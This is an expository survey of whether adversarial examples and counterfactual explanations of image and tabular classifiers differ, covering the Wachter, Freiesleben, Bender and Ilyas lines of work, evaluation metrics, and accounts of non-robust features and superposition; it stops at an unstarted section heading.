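The two searches are nearly the same, but on loan records the result is usually a readable change, such as a higher income, while on pixels it is usually a picture that looks unchanged. The dispute is about what causes this difference.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for machine learning in 2017. They accepted that an adversarial example is "a counterfactual by a different name", but gave two reasons for treating it differently. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) sets out these reasons and rejects them.

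One reason is the choice of distance. Standard attacks make small changes to many input values, whereas an explanation should involve only a few. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend the L1 distance, with each feature's change divided by that feature's typical spread in the data, so that income in pounds and age in years are comparable. Browne and Swift reply with an attack that changes a single pixel, which for most images was enough to make a network predict at least one wrong class. This edit is visible and as sparse as possible, but it explains nothing, so sparsity is not sufficient. Other distances may still work, and Zaher and colleagues later argued that a suitable perceptual metric can separate adversarial edits from explanatory ones.

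The other reason comes from the philosopher David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, in which a counterfactual statement describes the closest possible world where something had been different. Wachter and colleagues argue that a perturbed photograph lies outside the space of real images and so describes no possible world. Browne and Swift answer that manipulated images are common, and that adversarial images still fool networks after being printed and photographed with a poor camera. The best defence of Wachter and colleagues' argument is to replace "possible" with "likely to arise without someone trying to fool the network". Browne and Swift partly concede this, since they agree that such specific noise would hardly occur by chance.

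Browne and Swift think that whether a change explains a prediction depends only on what the changed features mean. They reason that an explanation has to make sense to the person who receives it, and that the computation is the same whether a vector holds pixel values or incomes. An explanation in terms of income works because people know what income is. They imagine a similar explanation for images, where a network labelled a picture "building" because a hidden unit that usually responds to hubcaps had an activation of 0.32, and would have labelled it "car" if the activation had been 0.87. This would require hidden units with stable meanings, but researchers have found units that respond to cats, foxes and cars.

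Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects that meaningful features do not prevent attacks. A loan applicant might discover that she can get the loan by claiming two more pets than she has. The number of pets is an easy feature to understand, but she has still tricked the system. Other researchers have produced understandable counterfactual images without giving the search any named features.

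Browne and Swift have a good answer to the pet example, which is that the edit does explain the decision because it shows that the model takes pets into account. They likewise argue that a counterfactual that names race or gender is explanatory even if it only provides a reason to disregard the model's decision.

### A definition based on the true label

Freiesleben wants a distinction that does not depend on anyone's intentions, and proposes three definitions:

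- an **alternative** is any input that receives a different prediction from the original;
- a **counterfactual** is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from the original;
- an **adversarial** is an alternative within a chosen distance ε that the model misclassifies.

Suppose a classifier gives the correct label to every input that has one. For a picture of a 3, the nearest input with a different prediction might be a 9 that looks rather like that 3. This 9 is a counterfactual, but there are no adversarial examples, because the classifier is never wrong. Counterfactuals and adversarial examples therefore cannot be the same kind of object.

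Freiesleben treats closeness as a less important difference between attacks and explanations. An attack still works if the edit is somewhat larger than necessary, but an explanation can mislead. If an edit raises an applicant's income and also changes her gender, she may conclude that gender mattered, even if the higher income alone would have changed the decision.

The thought experiment shows that the two definitions describe different objects. It does not refute the claim that the same search finds both, and Browne and Swift's argument depends only on that claim. The definition of an adversarial example also depends on a true label. Browne and Swift note that when a bank's model decides who gets credit, there is no independent fact for the decision to match. Freiesleben accepts that inputs without a true label cannot be adversarial, so the distinction does not apply to many of the decisions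 that people most want explained.

Misclassification is also a poor guide to what a model relies on. Suppose the earlier smile classifier relies on the copyright tag. If erasing the tag from a smiling face changes the prediction to "not smiling", the model is now wrong, so the edit counts as adversarial if it is small enough. This edit also shows which shortcut the model uses. A PGD edit made of invisible noise is adversarial by the same definition, but it doesn't show which shortcut the model uses. Most PGD edits would not count as counterfactuals either, because PGD does not look for the smallest edit.

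### How far apart are the solutions?

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the outputs of the two kinds of method mathematically. They assume that the model's score is linear near the input, f(x) = w · x + b. Wachter and colleagues' method minimises

(f(x′) − s)² + λ · ‖x′ − x‖₂²

where s is the desired score and λ is the weight on distance. For a linear score the solution is

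δ = (s − f(x)) · w / (λ + ‖w‖₂²)

With s = 0, which is the decision boundary, this edit points in the same direction as DeepFool's and is slightly shorter. The distance between the two solutions is

(|f(x)| / ‖w‖₂) · λ / (λ + ‖w‖₂²)

The first factor is the distance from the input to the boundary, so the solutions are closer together for inputs near the boundary. In the earlier two-feature example, that distance is 0.126 and ‖w‖₂² is 10. With λ = 1, the two solutions are only 0.011 apart, although the counterfactual method stops just short of the boundary. They coincide only in the limit as λ goes to 0. (The paper gives a positive value of λ for exact equality, but that value does not satisfy its own formula for the edit.)

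Pawelczyk and colleagues also compare two methods that search a generator's latent codes, C-CHVAE for counterfactual explanations and NAE for attacks. If both use the same generator and encoder, and every feature may change, their objectives are identical. If their searches stop at distances r₁ and r₂ from the original code, their outputs differ by at most L(r₁ + r₂), where L is the largest factor by which the generator can stretch a distance. Because this bound holds for any two codes within those distances, we learn little from it about these two methods in particular.

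Their experiments are more informative. They used records about income (Adult) and bail decisions (COMPAS), ranked the features by how each method changed them, and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the rankings are identical. The table shows the average correlations for neural networks.

| Explanation method | Attack | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues (gradient) | Carlini-Wagner (gradient) | 0.93 | 0.92 |
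| Wachter and colleagues (gradient) | DeepFool (gradient) | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Wachter and colleagues (gradient) | NAE (generator) | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| C-CHVAE (generator) | Carlini-Wagner (gradient) | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| C-CHVAE (generator) | DeepFool (gradient) | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| C-CHVAE (generator) | NAE (generator) | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The type of search matters more here than its purpose. An explanation method that follows gradients agrees more closely with a gradient attack than with a generator, even though generators are usually grouped with explanation methods.

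Wachter and colleagues could reply that the comparison removed every restriction they had relied on to separate explanations from attacks. All the methods used the L2 distance and could change any feature, including age. The results therefore show that, on tabular data, explanation methods without those restrictions make nearly the same edits as attacks. They do not show whether the same is true for images, where a linear approximation is much less accurate.

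### A meaningless edit can still be a true measurement

A flip puts an upper bound on the distance from the input to the decision boundary, whether the edit looks like a new hairstyle or like nothing recognizable. Ranking models by sensitivity, or checking whether an attacker could succeed, doesn't require interpreting the edit. But the edit's appearance can mislead someone who uses it to infer which feature the model relies on.

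The smallest edit is also not always the best evidence about which features a model relies on. Bender and colleagues (2025) give the example of a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious". Almost any faint combination of pixel changes will flip the prediction, so a larger change to the mouth that leaves everything else intact is more informative about the classifier. They also argue that an ugly image that correctly reveals a shortcut is more useful than a beautiful one that does not.

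### Do the flips carry over to a second model?

The most common test, which Bender and colleagues proposed in 2025, runs the edited images through a second model distilled from the first. The second model should learn the first one's general strategy, including its shortcuts, but not the quirks specific to its weights.

Papers report the result with two different denominators:

non-adversarial rate = (edits that flip both models) / (edits that flip the first model)

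non-adversarial flip rate = (edits that flip both models) / (edits attempted)

When both figures use the same set of attempts, the second is the first multiplied by the ordinary flip rate. The 2025 paper reports only the non-adversarial rate and the flip rate. Any report of a "non-adversarial" percentage should state its denominator.

*Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, an August 2026 paper on molecules, reports all three figures. The task is to change a classifier's prediction of whether a molecule from the Mutagenicity dataset causes mutations. The paper's own method, GDCE-I, edits molecules with a diffusion model, while XPlore follows gradients.

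| Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Non-adversarial flip rate | Chemically valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDCE-I | 0.970 | 0.913 | 0.886 | 0.744 |
| XPlore | 0.922 | 0.635 | 0.586 | 0.050 |

The two methods differ by 5 percentage points in flip rate, and by 30 points when the edit must also flip the second model. The last column shows that even edits that flip both models can be chemically impossible. XPlore's edits flip both in 58.6% of attempts, but at most 5% of its edited molecules obey the rules of chemical bonding, so more than half of its attempts passed the test with a molecule that cannot exist. This is partly because XPlore does not choose bond types, and the researchers made every bond it added a single bond.

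*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) reports non-adversarial flip rates for an image classifier of blond hair. They range from 12.0% for FastDiME to 92.0% for SCE, the method from the 2025 paper. Bender and Morik's own method, DiDAE, scores 42.0%. The second model, which they call a "ground-truth oracle", is a distilled copy of the original and can make the same mistakes.

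SCE has an advantage in this test because each of its successful edits has already transferred from one model to another. It searches for edits on a smoothed, distilled copy of the classifier and stops when the original classifier's prediction flips too. This makes its high score less surprising, but it doesn't mean the edits are bad.

Some evidence suggests that the test responds to what it should. When Bender and colleagues removed the diffusion model that keeps SCE's edits realistic, the non-adversarial rate on the synthetic Square dataset fell from 96.1% to 41.4%, and the flip rate fell from 100% to 48.5%.

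An edit can also fail the test simply because the search stopped right at the first model's boundary. The second model's boundary will not lie in exactly the same place, so a small difference between the models decides whether the flip carries over. Freiesleben notes that edits ending further beyond the boundary transfer better between models. A PGD search that runs to its full budget may therefore score higher than one that stops at the first flip, without its edits being any more meaningful. For a fair comparison, both methods should push their edits to the same margin in the new class.

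The published rates also vary between papers. SCE's non-adversarial flip rate on Square was 36.0% in the January 2026 paper and 92.1% in the October one. The October figure counts only the more confident of two attempts for each image, which tends to raise it, and the set-ups may have differed in other ways.

### Patterns that fool every model

In October 2026, Bender and colleagues raised a more basic objection to the test. A universal adversarial pattern is a single pattern that changes predictions on many images. If it also fools every classifier trained on the same data, all its flips transfer to the second model, and it gets a high non-adversarial flip rate without changing any image's content. Adding more models trained on the same data doesn't help.

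The problem may occur in practice. On photographs of faces, SCE's flips carried over for 96.5% of the images. When the researchers looked at 16 random photographs, many of SCE's edits were masks and textures that no longer looked like part of a face. The sample is small, and the judgement is the researchers' own. But Bender is the lead author of both papers, so he is criticising his own earlier method and test.

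The October paper offers two remedies: checking whether the edit changed the intended feature, and checking whether the edits help repair the model.

### Verified flips

The new version of DiDAE edits one component of an image at a time. A component is a direction in the representation space of a frozen encoder, ideally one that corresponds to a single concept, such as a jet of water. For each image and component, the method works as follows:

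1. Encode the image and read off the component's current value.
2. Move that value to the largest or smallest value found in real images, whichever brings the representation closer to the decision boundary.
3. Check whether a linear copy of the classifier changes its prediction on the edited representation. If so, count a latent flip. Otherwise, skip this edit.
4. Decode the representation into an image and run the real classifier on it.
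5. Encode the new image again. Count a verified flip only if the real classifier changed its prediction and the component moved in the requested direction.

Bender and colleagues tested this on a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats. They had filtered its training images so that water jets became a shortcut. The method ranked the water-jet component first and produced 444 latent flips. After decoding, 109 of these also flipped the real classifier, and 92 of those passed the final check.

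The component with the second-most latent flips had the automatic label "hertfordshire". Only 4 of its 309 latent flips passed. A ranking based on latent flips alone would have placed it among the classifier's main features.

Most of the water-jet flips disappeared when the researchers decoded the image, not at the direction check. PGD on embeddings ends before decoding, so it does not test whether flips survive that stage. However, the losses here also reflect a change of encoder, because the linear copy used CLIP and the real classifier used DINOv3.

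The direction check is fairly weak by itself. It tests only the sign of the change, so a component that moved at random would pass half the time. It also doesn't measure what else changed. On a classifier of freight and passenger cars, edits along a component called "tracks" often rearranged the whole scene. Sometimes they left an empty track, which the classifier labeled a freight car. Those edits can pass because the component did move. The check also can't detect when a pattern causes the encoder to mismeasure the component.

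PGD does not target a particular component, so a researcher must name one in advance to test whether the edit changed it as intended. If, after seeing the results, the researcher chose whichever component had changed most, almost any edit would look meaningful.

### Gain

The other remedy measures whether the edits help to repair the classifier. The repair method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, shows each successful edit to a teacher, which can be a person or a reliable model. If the edit changed the feature that defines the class, the teacher discards it. If it changed only something irrelevant, the edited image goes into the training set with its original label. An image of a freight car without tracks, for example, is still labelled "freight car". After further training, the researchers measure accuracy on real images:

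Gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

Gain is the share of errors that the repair removes. It was 21.6% for the classifier of freight and passenger cars, whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. Bender and colleagues average the accuracy over four groups (each class with and without the shortcut), so that rare combinations count as much as common ones.

They argue that a universal pattern cannot produce a high Gain, because a classifier that learns to ignore the pattern does not also learn to ignore tracks or water jets. This is plausible, and adversarial training on pixel noise usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. But a set of edits often contains both noise and real changes, and a high Gain does not show which of them produced it.

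The table gives the October results for the blond-hair classifier, whose training data linked hair colour to gender. DAE is an older method that moves every image along a single direction.

| Method | Non-adversarial rate | Non-adversarial flip rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastDiME | 28.5% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| DiME | 19.9% | 19.5% | 16.0% |
| DAE | 95.4% | 53.6% | 5.0% |
| DiDAE | 82.7% | 58.9% | 35.5% |
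| SCE | 96.5% | 96.5% | 23.4% |

SCE has the highest non-adversarial flip rate, but DiDAE's edits repair the classifier better. DAE's flips nearly always carry over, yet its edits hardly help repair the classifier, perhaps because each one changes hair colour and gender together. The average for DAE is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 13.8 points over four runs, and the figures for DiME and SCE come from a single run each.

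Gain can also be misleading. A high Gain does not mean that most flips were informative, because a few good edits can be enough to repair a classifier on a simple dataset. On Square, DiME's Gain was 69.1% even though its non-adversarial flip rate was only 8.0%. Conversely, a method could reveal perfectly that a classifier relies on hair colour and still have no Gain, because the teacher discards every edit that changes the hair.

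The teacher's labels also affect the result. On the hair classifier, Gain fell from 32.7% to 20.9% when the teacher gave one verdict per direction instead of one per image. Some published figures also rest on very few photographs. The railway classifier's test set has only 28 photographs of freight cars with tracks, so classifying one more of them correctly raises the average accuracy by about 0.9 percentage points, slightly more than the whole published improvement.

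### Did the prediction change in the correct direction?

A flip can also be evaluated against the true labels of both inputs. Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, do this for models that judge whether an image with text on it is harmful. In their benchmark, the picture and the text are each harmless alone but can be harmful together. For example, a picture of a machine producing banknotes becomes a reference to counterfeiting when the text reads "look like a million bucks". The researchers pair each harmful example with a harmless one that has the same picture but different text.

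Suppose each pair contains two versions of an input with different correct labels. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the model's prediction changes, and the correct flip rate counts a pair only if the model labels both versions correctly. With two possible labels, the prediction also changes when the model gets both versions wrong. Subtracting the correct flip rate from the flip rate therefore gives the share of pairs with both versions wrong, which Saha and colleagues call wrong-way sensitivity.

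Across 457 pairs with different text and 1,050 pairs with different images, the flip rate stayed below 50% in almost all tests. The best correct flip rates were 35% for the text pairs and 25% for the image pairs. Tossing a coin for each example would give a flip rate of 50% and a correct flip rate of 25%, so the best results were at or not far above chance. Calling every example harmful would give 0% on both rates.

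A high flip rate is desirable in this benchmark because each edit changes the correct answer. PGD usually aims to change the prediction without changing the true class. If the class does stay the same and the model's original prediction was right, every flip is an error, so the correct flip rate is 0% by definition. The measure becomes useful for PGD only after someone has labelled the edited inputs, because it can then separate edits that fooled the model from edits that turned the input into a real example of another class.

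The correct flip rate does not show why the model was right. A classifier that relies on copyright tags would get a perfect rate on pairs in which the tag and the smile always change together. Detecting this shortcut requires some pairs in which the smile changes and the tag stays the same.

### Auditing a set of PGD edits

A single procedure can combine the tests, starting with those that take the least work. It requires a working search and a record of the budget, the norm and the stopping rule.

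1. **Compare with random noise.** Apply random changes of the same size, in the same norm, to the same inputs. If they flip nearly as many predictions, the edits' direction has little to do with the flips. A clear difference rules out the explanation that any change of this size would have worked.

2. **Count the flips that carry over.** Distil at least two second models with different random starting weights, and use only inputs on which all the models agree before the edit. Push each edit to a fixed margin beyond the boundary, then report the share of all attempts that flip every model. This can rule out flips that depend on one particular set of weights. Flips that fail may still be true measurements of the first model's sensitivity.

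3. **Move the edits to other inputs.** Add the pixel changes from one image to many unrelated images. If they flip those predictions too, the pattern may be universal. If they do not, that particular pattern is not universal, which rules out the October objection for this edit. A pattern that does transfer still needs a look, because a copyright tag would also work on any photograph.

4. **Check a feature named in advance.** Write down which feature the edits are supposed to change and in which direction. Measure it with an encoder that played no part in the search, and compare its movement with the movement of other features and with the effect of random noise. This can rule out the claim that a flip was due to a feature that did not change. It cannot prove that the feature caused the flip if others moved as well.

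5. **Have people label a random sample.** They should not see the model's predictions, and nobody should remove unsuccessful or ugly edits first. Their labels rule out counting a real change of class as a model error, or an error as a real change. Bender and colleagues describe a blinded human study of unfiltered edits as a gap in their own evaluation. An oracle classifier can handle larger samples, but may share the tested model's weaknesses.

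6. **Retrain a copy of the model.** Add the edits that left the true class unchanged, with their original labels, and measure Gain on real images that include the rare combinations of features. Retrain another copy on the same number of inputs with random noise. If the first copy improves more, this rules out the explanation that any extra training would have helped equally. If it does not, the model may still rely on the feature, because Gain also depends on the teacher, the dataset and the number of edits.

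A set of edits that passes only the first check still measures how sensitive the model is to small changes. To name a feature the model relies on, a researcher also needs the fourth check and pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature.

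## Are the directions found by gradient search noise or real features?

The directions are usually a mixture of noise and real features. On an ordinary network, a typical PGD edit contains faint patterns that help classify new images, along with quirks of that network's weights. Researchers disagree about why those patterns are so fragile, but they agree more that edits become much easier to interpret when the model's training included adversarial images.

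### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that classifiers use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person could notice it. The paper defines a feature as a function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after the worst edit within the budget. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. For example, if the average is 0.3 and the worst edit lowers it by 0.5, the average becomes −0.2 and the feature points to the wrong class.

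To find out whether adversarial edits contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier only on images that looked mislabelled:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. Pick a wrong class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that always sends one class to the same other class.
3. Make a small adversarial edit that leads the classifier to predict the wrong class.
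4. Label the edited image with that wrong class. A picture that still looks like a dog might now have the label "cat".
5. Train a new classifier on the edited images alone.
6. Test it on unedited images with their true labels.

| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Edited, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
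| Edited, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test because it makes the visible content of every training image point to the wrong answer. A classifier that learned only from that content would score close to zero on the test images, so the 43.7% accuracy must come from the edits.

People may be able to see these patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses a study in which people tried to choose the label a computer had given an adversarial image. For most images, they chose correctly more often than chance would predict.

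### The published replies

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the edits also slightly strengthened visible features. He trained a linear classifier on the edited images using only ten provably robust features. Its test accuracy was 23.5% when the wrong labels were random, but only 6.8% when they followed the fixed rule. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that figure is for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%.) The random-label result therefore overstates the role of invisible patterns, but the fixed-rule result still holds.

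In a second reply, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh points out that a useful robust signal combined with a useless fragile one can meet the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept this but argue that their experiment rules out such features. An edit would flip only the useless part and leave the useful part attached to the wrong label, so the new classifier would fail on real images.

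Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unedited. He trained a network briefly, until it classified 63.1% of test images correctly, and kept only the 18,768 training images it got wrong. A new network trained on these images, with the first network's wrong labels, classified 49.7% of test images correctly. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels carry information about the first network, which the second network recovers. Engstrom and colleagues agree, but say that this information consists of useful features. If the first network labels green pictures "frog", the second learns from those mistakes to associate green with frogs, which is often right.

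The most important reply came in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), where Nakkiran built edits from which a network learns nothing useful. His search lowers the loss for the wrong class on the attacked network while lowering the loss for the true class on ten other networks. The table compares his edits with those from ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The wrong class is always the next one in the list.

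| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's edits |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that fool the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Edits that fool a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the edits: unedited images given their true class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the edits: unedited images given the next class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Both kinds of edit fool the attacked network almost every time, but only ordinary PGD edits also fool other networks or can be used to train a new network to classify real images. Even with ordinary PGD, the new network's predictions matched the visible content (40.4%) more often than the hidden patterns (23.7%). How much a network learns from these patterns therefore depends on the perturbation budget and norm.

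Nakkiran also showed that fragility can arise without any fragile patterns in the data. He trained a ResNet18 to separate all-black from all-white images with faint pixel noise, with 10% of them mislabelled. A simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task. The ResNet18 memorised the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 was then enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data prevented this.

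Engstrom and colleagues responded that they had never meant to attribute every adversarial example to useful features. They claim that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because the useful but fragile patterns would remain.

### Which of the two PGD finds

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how much adversarial edits exploit real features and how much they exploit weaknesses of a single network. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights. They measured how much the edit changed the four networks' average output, then divided that by the usual difference in output between real images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the edit changed the other networks' output about as much as a real change of class would. A score near 0 indicates a weakness of the attacked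 network alone, which they call an adversarial bug.

A sizeable share of the successful edits were bugs at small budgets, but at larger budgets PGD mostly changed patterns that the other networks also used. Crawford and colleagues infer that bugs often require smaller changes to the input, but that gradients tend to lead to predictive patterns once the budget is large enough to change them. If so, a minimum-norm search may be especially likely to return bugs.

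They also found a check that needs no second network. They took images edited at a budget of 16/255 and applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. Images edited with ordinary PGD kept the wrong label 95.1% of the time. Images edited with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the true class. The check makes sense only for models whose training included those changes, since other models were not trained to ignore them.

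### Useful for one kind of training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether these patterns are real features. They argue that a real feature should help under several kinds of training, not just when a network learns from labels. They built one set of images containing only a trained network's robust features and another containing only its non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set with labels and with three methods that use no labels, such as removing added noise from images. They fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with natural images.

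In the worst case among the four methods on CIFAR-10, this ratio was 0.79 for the robust images and 0.31 for the non-robust ones. Li and colleagues therefore describe non-robust features as shortcuts tied to one kind of training. However, they extracted the features from networks trained with labels, which favours that kind of training. A shortcut that works only for classifiers is also still relevant to someone probing a classifier, because they want to know what that classifier uses.

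Ilyas and colleagues reported that ordinary training on images meant to contain only robust features produces a fairly robust classifier, which suggested that cleaning the data could remove the fragility. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the classifier's accuracy under attack at 8/255 was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the images still contained non-robust features.

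### Too many features in too few dimensions

A rival account attributes the fragility to how the network encodes the data. A layer with 500 values can represent thousands of features by giving each one a direction in the 500-dimensional space, which researchers call superposition. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly changes the readings of others, an effect called interference.

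Suppose the reading for "tomato" is usually between 0 and 1, and 200 other features each overlap with it by 0.05. Raising all 200 by 0.1 adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 to the tomato reading, although no single feature has changed much. In real images, only a few of the 200 are active at once, so the interference stays small, but PGD can activate them all. The resulting edit would look like noise because the features have nothing in common except their overlap with "tomato".

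*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* tests this in small networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 hidden units. Making the features rarer in the data led the networks to pack in more of them and also made the networks easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, but the trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition.

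In a full-size ResNet18, the researchers could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because they had no way to change superposition directly. They used the error of sparse autoencoders to estimate superposition, reasoning that densely packed features are harder to separate. The error was lower for more robust networks, as the theory predicts. But adversarial training might also make a layer's activity simpler in other ways, which would lower the error too.

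Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which the true class is known after any edit. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the class with the most evidence is correct. A linear network has to pass this information through a narrow layer. For a change from class j to class k, the theory gives the best L2 edit as

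δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where W is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_j and w_k are the weight vectors of the two classes. PGD's edits had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this direction. That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because in a linear network the formula is simply the gradient of the margin, which PGD follows anyway.

The control experiment is more informative about the cause. When the narrow layer had one dimension for every class, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples, because every edit that changed the prediction also changed the true class. The experiments also suggest why attacks transfer between models. When strong correlations in the data forced separately trained networks into the same arrangement of features, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when the data did not constrain the arrangement.

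Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers that had a narrow layer before the class scores on photographs. They used the overlaps between the class weight vectors to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes not involved in the flip. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks also succeeded with ten dimensions, so overlap between the classes cannot fully explain them. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability but is not necessary for it.

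The two accounts disagree on whether a pattern's fragility depends on the network. For Ilyas and colleagues, it depends on the data and the allowed edits. For Stevinson and colleagues, the same pattern can be robust in a network that gives it its own direction and fragile in one where its direction overlaps with others. The relabelling experiment does not settle this, because a new network could also learn something about each overlapping feature from an edit that activates many of them. A decisive test would vary the amount of superposition in a large image network while keeping its data and accuracy fixed.

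### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even after the worst edit within the budget:

minimise over θ: the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Each training step runs PGD on the images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the edited versions. A fragile pattern does little to lower that loss, because PGD can reverse it.

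Robust accuracy has risen much since 2017. Wu, Song and colleagues trained a large vision transformer on real and diffusion-generated images for their 2025 conference paper, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They reported 74.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network and 71.07% for the model that then led RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. The transformer's accuracy on unedited images was 95.76%, so AutoAttack still flipped about one prediction in five. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, robust accuracy was only 44.07%.

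### Why the gradients become readable

Ilyas and colleagues prove a result for a simple case that shows how adversarial training can change the gradient. The two classes are normally distributed around opposite centres, and the classifier is linear. In each direction, the classifier's gradient is proportional to the centre's distance from zero divided by the variance.

Suppose the class centres lie at a distance of 1 from zero along a visible direction with a variance of 1, and at a distance of 0.1 along a faint direction with a variance of 0.001. The faint direction is the better predictor because its centres lie 3.2 standard deviations from zero, compared with 1 for the visible direction. It is also fragile, since a shift of 0.1 erases the average difference. The ordinary gradient is (1, 100), so it points almost entirely in the faint direction.

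Adversarial training makes the classifier act as if each variance v were larger:

v_robust = v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

The term 1/λ is zero without an attack and positive when the attack has a budget. With 1/λ at 0.1, the two variances become 1.19 and 0.11, and the gradient becomes (0.84, 0.90). Its angle to the line between the class centres falls from 84° to 41°. A step along this gradient changes the visible direction almost as much as the faint one. The proof covers only linear classifiers, so it suggests an explanation for deep networks but does not establish one.

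The observation that the gradients of robust models look more meaningful is several years old, and Ilyas and colleagues credit it to Tsipras and colleagues. In another early demonstration, style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture, failed with an ordinary ResNet but worked with an adversarially trained one.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju proposed a more general explanation in 2023, based on the data manifold. A gradient points in the direction the model is most sensitive to. If a model hardly responds to changes that lead away from realistic images, its gradient must lie mostly along the manifold, and changes in that direction look like real variation. Adversarial training would then be only one way to get readable gradients.

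This argument fits the finding that PGD edits of letters lay almost perpendicular to the manifold on ordinary networks. It also fits Stevinson and colleagues' expectation that edits that exploit interference will leave the manifold, because real images do not activate features in those combinations. But the argument becomes circular if researchers measure sensitivity with the same gradient they want to explain. In a fair test, they would search for the worst off-manifold edit of a fixed size, because random noise would be too weak a test. They would then check whether models that withstand that edit have readable gradients, including models that never had adversarial training.

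### Do the edits really change the class?

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether robust classifiers produce more convincing edits. They took 300 ImageNet photographs and tried to turn the subject of each into a related class, such as a cheetah into a leopard. A diffusion model made the edits while the gradient of one classifier steered it towards the new class. Other classifiers, which they call oracles, then labelled the edited images.

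The standard version of the method replaces the tested classifier's gradient with that of an adversarially trained classifier, after rotating the second gradient to within 30° of the first. The table shows results with and without this replacement. The oracle columns give the lowest and highest shares of images that any one oracle assigned to the new class.

| Tested classifier | Flips its own prediction, with help | Oracles agree, with help | Oracles agree, without help |
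|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 84% | 66–76% | 65–76% |
| UNet, trained on noisy images | 99% | 36–57% | 5–30% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 3–10% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 1–20% |
| Swin | 90% | 30–64% | 1–28% |
| SimCLR | 45% | 7–20% | 1–3% |

Only the adversarially trained classifier produced edits that convinced the oracles about 70% of the time, although four of the other classifiers had higher flip rates. The diffusion model alone did not prevent adversarial edits. Without the adversarially trained classifier, most edits that fooled the ordinary classifiers convinced hardly any of the oracles.

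The columns with help from the robust classifier make the ordinary classifiers look better than they are. When Väth and colleagues used a classifier with random weights, the oracles still assigned 14–23% of its edited images to the new class. Those changes can only have come from the robust classifier. The help therefore makes the edits more convincing, but they then explain the robust classifier instead of the ordinary one.

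The comparison favours the adversarially trained ResNet-50 because it served as an oracle for every classifier except itself, and it was usually the strictest. With ConvNeXt as the oracle, the ResNet-50 led Swin by only 69% to 64% with help, but by 69% to 28% without it. The ResNet-50's edits also changed the images more, with an LPIPS of 0.38 compared with 0.29 to 0.34 for the others, which may explain some of its advantage.

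### Edits to models of the brain

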